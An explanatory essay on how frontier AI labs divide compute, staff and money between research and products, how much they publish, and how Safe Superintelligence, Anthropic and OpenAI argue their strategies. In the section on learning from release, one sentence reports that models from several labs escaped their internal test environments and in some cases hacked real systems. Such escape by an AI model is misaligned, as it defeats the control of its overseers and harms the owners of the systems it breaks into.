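# How frontier AI labs are organised: research, products, secrecy and publication

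## What a frontier lab does and what it must decide

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains, or has the funding to train, some of the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Many of their researchers came from universities, where people build careers by publishing their findings. The labs are now very large businesses, or parts of them. OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

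Every lab has to decide how much to rely on product sales for income and how much of its research to publish. These choices are separate, since a lab can sell a great deal and still publish freely, or sell nothing and keep its research secret. OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have all changed course on at least one of them.

### From experiment to sale

Work on a new model begins with exploratory research. Researchers try an idea, such as a different network design or a new mix of training data, on small models. They repeat the promising ideas at larger sizes, because many changes that help a small model don't help a large one. They also generate artificial training data and train complete models that the lab never releases. The lab commits to a final training run only after this work, and that run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or longer. All of this takes compute, the processing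 power that a lab uses to run experiments, train models and serve users.

The final training run accounts for a minority of a lab's spending on research and development (R&D) compute, though it gets most of the attention. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers' spending on R&D compute with the cost of training the models they released. The totals for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, came from their filings before listing in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of a training run by dividing the number of arithmetic operations in it by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. Final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

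The sample is only three companies, and the estimates depend on guesses about how efficiently the chips ran. MiniMax's figure drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others, yet all three spent most of the money on something other than the run that produced a named model. A good part of a lab's research budget therefore buys knowledge of what works. Competitors might be able to copy that knowledge for much less than it cost to acquire, which is a large part of why labs are tempted to keep it secret.

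Safety testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Staff probe the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and for unintended behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Other safety researchers work on long-term problems that aren't tied to a single release. Anthropic disclosed that it used about 6% of its research compute for safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The company called the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally.

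Product engineers then turn the model into something people will pay for, such as a chat application, a coding tool, or an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. Sales staff sign up the customers. The engineers also spend much of their time making the model faster and cheaper to run. Every answer uses additional compute, whereas ordinary software costs little to run for one more user.

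### One stock of chips, one stock of people

A chip that is serving a customer cannot run an experiment at the same time, and this causes most of the conflict inside frontier labs. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for serving users; in 2024 research had the larger share. Anthropic leans further towards research. Most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

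Compute is by far the largest expense in a frontier lab's budget. Using press reports of Anthropic's projections, Epoch AI estimated the company's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them for customers. That leaves under a third for salaries and everything else. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) calculates that by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts compute at 58% of that quarter's revenue.

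People are the other scarce input, and they are hard to separate from the chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relation this way: a researcher with no compute cannot tell good ideas from bad ones, and chips are of no use until somebody has an experiment for them. Tadepalli borrows a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

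progress in software ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.46. Doubling only the chips speeds it up by about 1.37, and doubling both speeds it up by 2. The exponents are one modeller's estimate, and unlike Tadepalli's description, the formula allows a lab to make up for a shortage of one input with enough of the other. In either case, when a product team borrows engineers from research, the chips left in research become less valuable, and taking chips from research likewise makes its engineers less valuable.

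AI has begun to blur the line between staff and compute. KSL reported that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, and that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Because agents run on chips, a lab that uses them heavily shifts some of its spending from wages to compute, and has one more use competing for its chips.

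Researchers may leave over how much compute they get. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of the technology behind today's language models. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI, as Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*. The timing suggests that the cut contributed to his departure but doesn't prove it. Some AI start-ups, however, had rented more capacity than they could use, according to brokers who spoke to The Information for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

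### Research-first and product-first

A research-first lab assigns its staff and compute mainly by research goals, with products secondary or absent, while a product-first lab assigns them mainly by what its products need next. Most labs fall somewhere in between. Useful clues to a lab's position are who allocates the compute, whom the head of research reports to, where the money comes from and how staff get promoted, while mission statements are of little help.

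A lab's use of compute is the most telling sign of its priorities. Anthropic has argued that compute shows where developers are putting their effort and that outsiders can verify it more easily than most inputs to research, according to Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes how the Seattle research institute uses a scheduling program to allocate chips by time budgets and fair shares, with the stated aim of favouring high-impact research. Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes intervenes to move resources to projects he thinks important, according to *硅谷AI现状* by 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site summarising other outlets' reporting.

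The headline split of compute between research and customers can mislead, though, because "R&D" in a company's accounts includes training the next model it means to sell. A lab could put 70% of its compute into R&D and still be product-first if it chose its experiments to fit the product calendar. A better guide to a lab's priorities is whose computing jobs it stops when chips run short.

The reporting line matters for the same reason. A head of research who reports directly to the chief executive can refuse a request from the product side and have the refusal stand, which is harder for one who reports to a head of product, especially in the month before a launch.

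A lab's funding limits what it can decide. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. On those figures, its customers are paying for its research, so it has to keep them. A start-up funded by investors has more freedom until the money runs out. SpaceX, which now owns the lab behind the Grok chatbot, fits neither case well. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, it makes more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. The lab's own researchers and product managers have to compete for chips with rivals who will pay heavily to rent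 them.

Promotion is the hardest of the four to see from outside. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared academic and industrial researchers using some 9,000 AI papers with published code. Both groups write papers and code, but academics tend to treat code as a means to a publication, while in industry good code earns researchers standing in its own right and can make money for their employer. The study did not look at promotion rules inside frontier labs, but it suggests asking whether researchers there are promoted for discovering something or for shipping it. The answer matters most for long-horizon research, which nobody expects to improve a product for several years and which may never do so. If annual reviews count launches, researchers doing this work will have nothing to show.

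### Degrees of disclosure

A lab can share what it has learned in several forms, described here from most to least open. The most open is to release the code, the training data and the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough compute can then rebuild the model. A full paper gives enough detail for a competent reader to repeat the work. A technical report without methods gives results and little else. In 2023, for example, OpenAI published GPT-4's test scores but withheld the model's size and the make-up of its training data. A system card, or model card, is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, normally issued at release. A lab can also offer customers a product without explaining how it works. Finally, it can say nothing, and outsiders may not even know that a model exists, though the lab's staff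 use it every day.

This order is based on how much of the work an outsider could repeat. Someone worried mainly about danger would choose a different order. A regulator, for example, may learn more from a frank system card than from a model's weights.

Labs are more open about some things than others. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks that people be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system. Foster (2025) observes in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* that many firms meet only part of that standard, and with conditions attached. Critics call this "open washing". Meta let businesses download and use its Llama models for free, within limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek licensed its R1 model on terms close to open source. Both companies released their models' weights but not the training data.

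Anthropic shows the opposite mixture. It keeps its weights closed, but in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it published figures on its use of compute and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026, the month after that post, the evaluation group METR had unusually close access to the company while it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the group's conclusions about risk and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ..."

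### Legal forms, and ten labs compared

Frontier labs commonly take one of four legal forms. A non-profit has no shareholders and must spend any surplus on its mission. A division of a larger company spends what the parent's managers allot to it. A private start-up belongs to its founders, staff and investors, and in the United States it need not publish its accounts. A public benefit corporation is a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

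A lab's legal form doesn't reliably show where it falls on the scale. Anthropic has a public purpose in its charter and some of the largest sales in the industry, while SSI, an ordinary start-up, was founded to do research without products. A stock-market listing may do more than a charter to make a lab disclose information. Denain and Wu name the filings that come with a listing as their best source on how companies use compute. SpaceX has been listed since June 2026 (Parekh 2026, *AI*), and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public that October.

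Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines. Mistral is a French lab. Ai2 does not train frontier models, but the table includes it as the most open of the labs. Entries describe the position in December 2026 unless a year appears beside the lab's name or in the cell, in which case they describe that year.

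| Lab | Legal form | Source of money | Main products | Flagship weights open? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation (2025) | Sales and investors | ChatGPT, Codex, developer access | No | System cards, some papers |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Sales and investors | Claude | No | System cards, safety research, figures on compute use |
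| Google DeepMind | Division of Google | Google | Gemini | No | Papers, model cards |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division of Meta | Meta, chiefly from advertising | Assistant in Meta's apps (2025) | Llama: yes, within licence limits (2025) | Papers, model cards (2025) |
| SpaceXAI | Division of SpaceX | SpaceX, chiefly from renting out compute | Grok | No; some older models open (2025) | Model cards (2025) |
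| SSI (2025) | Private start-up | Investors | None | No model released | Almost nothing |
| Thinking Machines (2025) | Public benefit corporation | Investors | Tinker, a service for adapting models | No flagship model released | Research posts, some code |
| DeepSeek (2025) | Private company | Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer | Chatbot, developer access | Yes | Detailed technical reports |
| Mistral (2025) | Private start-up | Investors and sales | Le Chat, models for businesses | Some models | Some technical reports |
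| Ai2 | Non-profit | Gifts and grants | Free models and research tools | Yes | Papers, code, training data |

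## The case for research without products

Most people who argue for labs without products have worked at labs that sell products. The best known is Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. Jerry Tworek, another senior OpenAI researcher, resigned in January 2026 to pursue research he thought was hard to do there.

Supporters of research without products argue that a lab that sells a product needs a steady supply of visible improvements, because customers can switch to a rival at any time. An idea that may take four years, and may fail, has to compete for chips and engineers with a change that will make the next release a little better. Picking the small change is sensible each time, but after several years the lab has done little else. A rival's launch can also push a lab to release a model before its researchers think it is ready. A lab with no customers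 can put everything into one hard problem and choose when to show the result.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025), Sutskever said that companies love scaling, which means training ever larger models on more data by a known recipe. They can be fairly sure of getting something for their money, which they can't be with research. As a result, he argued, everyone came to do the same thing, and the industry ended up with "more companies than ideas".

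He also suspects that launches distort training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks chosen by engineers and learns from its scores. Sutskever thinks the engineers often take inspiration, without meaning to, from the public tests they want the new model to do well on. He was by then describing companies from the outside, and he offered this as a possible explanation for why models did so well on tests but made basic mistakes in ordinary work. His example was a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

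### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The founders planned a "straight shot", meaning that the company would work directly towards a safe superintelligence and sell nothing on the way. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product", and says that product cycles will not distract it and that its business model protects safety work from short-term commercial pressure. It intends to advance its models' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

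Sutskever told Bloomberg, in remarks that GZERO Media quoted, that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that the company would "not do anything else up until then". This went further than the argument against products requires. A lab can stay out of the market and still publish papers or give away a small model, but SSI has done neither.

SSI quickly found investors. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees and a reported valuation of $5 billion, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm*. All of it was cash, as Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024) noted, whereas some AI start-ups take part of their funding as cloud computing credits. Gross said in remarks published by Business Day (2024) that the company wanted investors who understood that it would spend "a couple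 of years" on research and development before bringing its product to market. One of the investors was NFDG, a partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman.

By February 2025, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) was seeking more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion, according to Nolan's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup* (2025). It raised $2 billion that April at a valuation of $32 billion, more than six times its valuation seven months earlier, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google competes directly with SSI, also invested, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. SSI had no revenue and had shown nothing publicly, so investors were presumably paying for Sutskever's record, which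 runs from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the current AI boom, to OpenAI's reasoning models.

Meta then tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, but Gross left on 29 June 2025 and joined Meta's new superintelligence lab. Sutskever took over as chief executive and made Levy president. In a message to staff and investors, included in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), he wrote that the company had the compute and team it needed and would see its work through. Patel later asked him whether a co-founder would leave if breakthroughs were close. Sutskever replied that Gross had in effect accepted Meta's offer, had gained "a lot of near-term liquidity", and was the only person to leave SSI for Meta. This explains the departure but doesn't show how well the research was going. The departure also suggests that any lab without income is vulnerable to such offers,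 because its staff hold shares that may take years to turn into money and a rich competitor can pay them immediately.

On 27 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI after "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Nvidia gave no figure, but Verdict reported that Bloomberg had put the deal at $5 billion. SSI expects the deal to increase its compute tenfold within a year. In a post quoted in Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI wrote that its research had reached the point of being "worth scaling". An informed outsider's decision to invest on that scale after seeing the research is better evidence than anything SSI had offered before. However, Nvidia is not a neutral judge, because it makes the chips that SSI will now use. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) expected Nvidia to recover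 the investment through processor sales.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the total raised over the three rounds at about $8 billion and the staff at roughly 50, or about $160 million per employee.

Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast in July that the company would launch its first model in August. Globes reported on 26 August that the launch would come by early the following week. It also reported experts' guesses that the model would update its weights as it read, and so remember what it had read after a conversation ended. Ordinary models forget it because their weights stay fixed after training.

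According to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026), SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 26 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, and a second round of rumours in October had not led to a release either. SSI never announced a launch, so it hasn't missed a deadline of its own. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that the company will still have released nothing by the end of 2028.

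### An "age of research"

Sutskever used the history of the field to explain to Patel why 50 people might find something that the far larger staffs of OpenAI and Google have missed. From 2012 to 2020, he said, researchers tinkered and looked for interesting results. From about 2020 to 2025, they scaled up. Computers are now so big, he argued, that making them a hundred times bigger would improve the models without transforming them, so the field is back in an "age of research".

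Sutskever thinks researchers need to discover why models generalise so much worse than people, carrying so little of what they learn over to new situations. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, with nobody scoring each attempt. He compared today's models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. A second student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He said he had ideas about what gives people this advantage but would not discuss them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Listeners therefore cannot judge the idea the company is based on.

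Past discoveries needed few chips, which supports Sutskever's case. Researchers built AlexNet on two graphics processors. The experiments behind the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, needed no more than 64 processors from 2017, which Sutskever estimates are equal to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only because people later tested it at increasingly large sizes. If SSI has 50 ideas but few chips, it will have serious difficulty telling the next transformer from an idea that breaks down at larger sizes.

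Sutskever replied that the gap in compute was smaller than it looked. SSI had raised $3 billion at the time. Its rivals had raised far more, but they spent much of it on serving customers, and a company with a product also needs salespeople, engineers and research into product features. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. "It's a question of what you do with it," Sutskever said, adding that the big labs split their research compute among many kinds of models and lines of work.

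The figures support Patel on quantity. Serving customers takes no more than about half of the compute at OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves research budgets much larger than SSI's. The case for SSI therefore depends on focus. If most of a big lab's experiments serve the next release, 50 people with one aim might do more towards a discovery than their budget suggests. Nobody outside the big labs can measure how much of their research serves the next release. SSI's tenfold expansion is consistent with Sutskever's earlier statement that proving an idea takes modest compute while building the best system takes a great deal. But it means SSI will need large amounts of money much sooner than a purely theoretical institute would.

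Sutskever also predicted that the big labs' methods would "go some distance and then peter out", while still earning enormous revenue. A year later there was little sign that the methods were petering out, and Anthropic was crediting Claude with leading a good part of its research. The prediction had no date, so it may yet come true, but every month of progress by the usual methods makes a separate lab for new ones harder to justify to its funders.

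### From straight shot to gradual release

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever said "Maybe." He saw merit in staying out of day-to-day competition, but gave two reasons why the plan might change. Superintelligence might take a long time to arrive, and he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI "out there impacting the world", because people, including most AI researchers, cannot really imagine such a system if they have only read about it. Over the previous year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance".

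He added that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that the open question was what to release first. He now imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager and ignorant, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. Such an AI could not be complete before anyone used it, because it would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error on the job.

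This weakens the 2024 plan. Sutskever had promised to do nothing else until safe superintelligence existed, which suggested that the company would settle safety in the laboratory. If the system does much of its learning after release, part of the safety work must also happen then, among users and under whatever competition exists. A narrower promise remains, to sell no chatbots or coding tools while the research is under way, and SSI has kept it so far. The interview changed the company's reasons for staying silent, but the company has stayed silent for another year.

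The research may also take longer than investors were told. Sutskever expected an AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045, but Gross had asked investors for a couple of years of research, and those ended in 2026. SSI publishes no accounts, so outsiders can only guess how long $8 billion will last, and a tenfold increase in compute will shorten that time.

### Other companies that put research first

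Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, also began as a group of well-known researchers with investors' money, but it started selling Tinker, its service for adapting models, within its first year. It has published research posts and some code. Tinker is a fairly light commercial burden because customers do much of the adapting themselves and the lab doesn't have to build a mass-market application. But the lab still has to support users, and their complaints reach engineers who would otherwise be running experiments.

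Nvidia has also invested in Thinking Machines. Nvidia says the two companies plan, under a multiyear agreement, to install at least one gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems, partly to train frontier models and partly to run the platforms that Thinking Machines offers to others. FutureSearch's central forecast for SSI is a quarter of a gigawatt in 2028. This compares a plan with a forecast, and Thinking Machines' small early product may have had little to do with the difference. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that a lab must stay away from customers to get the compute it needs.

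Yann LeCun left Meta after more than a decade to found AMI Labs, which is funded by private investors. The company works on world models, which learn, for instance from video, to predict how physical surroundings will change. LeCun thinks they are a better route to capable machines than language models. He has argued for open research throughout his career. If AMI Labs follows his preference, it will be a useful comparison with SSI, as a company that puts research ahead of sales and lets others read the results. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research for years, started his own venture in August 2026. It is only four months old, so it can't show much about how long investors will wait.

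### Investors, failures and outside scrutiny

Critics of the straight shot doubt that a lab can escape commercial pressure by giving up customers, because someone still has to fund it. Globes reported in August 2026, citing unnamed estimates, that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The report is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with Baker's podcast remark, in which an investor named a launch month though the company had not.

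Defenders can point to the behaviour of SSI's investors, who have waited more than two years for a first product. Nvidia put in the largest sum yet while there was still nothing to sell. Sutskever also refused to sell to Meta, although a sale would have brought the early backers a quick return. Unlike customers, who can cancel any month, investors have the most influence when a company needs more money. A research-first lab can therefore expect long quiet periods between funding rounds, but it needs something to show investors at each one. SSI could show its work to Nvidia in private, which protected its secrets but also means that it has to persuade only a few rich firms, some of which have their own interests in the outcome.

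A lab without users may also learn about its failures late. Patel told Sutskever he could think of no other engineering field where people had made a product safe mainly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they once did, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used them, noticed the faults and corrected them. OpenAI and others make a similar argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models so that developers and society learn from their use.

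Sutskever replied that SSI would release its system gradually too, which accepts most of Patel's point. A better defence is that learning from failure works only while the failures are small enough to recover from. The world can recover from a single air crash, but it might not recover from a disaster caused by a superintelligence. On that view, a lab should do as much as it can before its first release. SSI might also study its rivals' mistakes, which happen in public. But the company says that its technical approach is different from theirs, and the more different it is, the less it can learn from their mistakes. SSI also has only about 50 employees to find the faults that millions of users would run into within days.

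The hardest objection to answer is that a lab that neither sells products nor publishes research is accountable to nobody outside it. A company that releases no model has no occasion to issue a system card. SSI promises that safety will always stay ahead of its models' abilities, but it has published no measure of either. FutureSearch thinks SSI could build a frontier-class model around June 2030 without having shown the public anything.

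SSI could describe its safety tests or let independent evaluators in without taking on customers or revealing how its models learn. Its supporters might say that publishing its methods would help less careful competitors, but that is a reason to keep only the methods secret. They might also say that a model nobody can use harms nobody, but this argument gets weaker as the company's models get stronger, since its own staff may use them and outsiders may steal them. Sutskever himself told Patel that companies should show governments and the public how powerful AI had become, because they would want to act once they could see it.

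## The case for paying for research with products

Supporters of the commercial model, which OpenAI and Anthropic both follow, say that revenue from customers pays for experiments no donor would fund. They also say that releasing models makes AI safer, because users find faults that laboratory tests miss and the public gets used to each model before a stronger one arrives. Another argument for selling AI is that it lets people see how powerful the technology has become, which Sutskever also wants.

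### Sales, investment and compute

The argument starts with cost. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on its strategy, Anthropic wrote that training a frontier system cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. No donor has offered an AI lab anything close to that, and SSI's investors have put in less than that in total.

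Product sales cover some of a lab's costs directly and help it raise money from investors for more. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by May 2026, according to AlgeriaTech. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. In June 2026 Anthropic took its first formal step towards a stock market listing by submitting a confidential draft prospectus. In November Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for a total of some $79 billion before fees. That is more than half of what it had previously raised. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

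Much of this money will be spent on compute, which researchers need to turn their ideas into results. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. That is about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company is counting on much more growth.

These figures are good evidence that a private lab needs a very large income to stay at the frontier, but not that the income must come from selling AI. Google can pay for DeepMind out of its other businesses, and SpaceX can pay for Grok by renting out chips. Public money is also possible in principle, since governments paid for the Hubble telescope and the collider.

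A large foundation could afford to fund safety research, but not to build the frontier model that the safety researchers study. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute for safety, applied to the first half of 2026, comes to a few hundred million dollars.

The cost of research doesn't show that a lab dependent on sales can still refuse to ship a model it considers unsafe, although people often combine that claim with the funding argument. If anything, a company with $800 billion of compute to pay for loses more from each month of delay, so evidence for the claim has to come from how commercial labs have behaved.

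### Learning from release

OpenAI set out its case for iterative deployment in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" because it would give people and governments time to understand the technology, feel its effects and write rules while the stakes were fairly low. The company hoped to learn through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

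OpenAI gave a fuller reason in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It no longer expected AGI to arrive as a single event. If each system is only somewhat stronger than the last, a developer can learn from the current one how to make the next one safe. But today's systems are a poor guide if a sudden jump is coming, and the developer should treat them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it held this older view when it held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

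Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed that history. He pointed out that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 in steps, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. On this reading, the policy favours gradual release, which can include holding a model back for months.

Some indirect evidence suggests that outsiders find faults a lab's staff miss. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a plan for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic aims to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, than everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic probably wouldn't need that goal if its testers were already better. But bounty hunters aren't customers, and a lab could pay them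 to attack a model it never sold.

Release also comes too late to help with failures that happen inside the lab. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems.

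The claim that gradual release lets society adjust is harder to test. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around it, such as seat belts. Those systems took decades to develop, but labs now replace their best models every few months, so people may still be getting used to one model when the next appears.

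### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

Anthropic is the best test of the commercial model, because its founders said from early on that safety was their reason for building AI. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five former OpenAI colleagues founded it in 2021. In 2019, several members of the founding team had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The team then led the training of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

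In *Core views*, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need the strongest models to work on. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some remedies, such as having a model criticise its own answers against a written set of principles, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a remedy changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could prove it. It argued that buying access from another company would not be enough, because researchers need to develop a model themselves to retrain it or study its inner workings.

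That last argument has weakened since 2023, because anyone can now download the weights of capable models such as DeepSeek's and do this kind of research on them. It still holds for the strongest closed models.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to others once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. ChatGPT came out that November, so Anthropic may have given up an early lead in chatbots. At the time, however, it had no customers or sales to lose by waiting.

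In the note *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the 2023 essay unpersuasive because it hardly discussed incentives. Matuschak wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster, and that a company that means to resist has to explain how. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety write, Anthropic has already given in to that pressure. Its leaders reportedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The discussion describes impressions rather than a written promise, but nobody would now say that Anthropic has a policy of keeping Claude second-best.

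Amodei's answer, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and people who take jobs there tell the companies they turned down that this practice was why. Those companies then become more interested in it. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

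Some evidence supports him. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, as Anthropic (2026) recounts. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. This evidence doesn't establish whether the gain in safety outweighs the extra speed that another strong competitor adds.

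### Trustees, founders and shareholders

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may accept a loss for the sake of safety. They must also consider the people its conduct affects, but they decide for themselves how to balance safety and those people's interests against profit.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to influence who those directors are. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist;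 one seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees receive regular briefings on Anthropic's risk reports. They can ask for an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewers. None of these powers lets them stop a release. To do that, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected.

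The seven founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders to force a release, even if they want the revenue. The founders' share lapses if the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

This arrangement protects the founders' freedom to be reckless as much as their freedom to be cautious. The trust is a limited check on them because, on Mowshowitz's reading, they can overrule it with the employees' support. Shortly before the prospectus appeared, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

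Investors do not seem to have minded any of this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some could discount the shares because of Anthropic's public benefit status, but the company sold them above the expected price range.

### Where safety research sits

Safety research at Anthropic draws on the same money and chips as the company's other work. In 2023 Anthropic divided its research into capabilities work, which makes models better at any task, and two kinds of safety work. "Alignment capabilities" covers new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" covers tests of whether those methods work, including attempts to read a model's reasoning from its internal computations.

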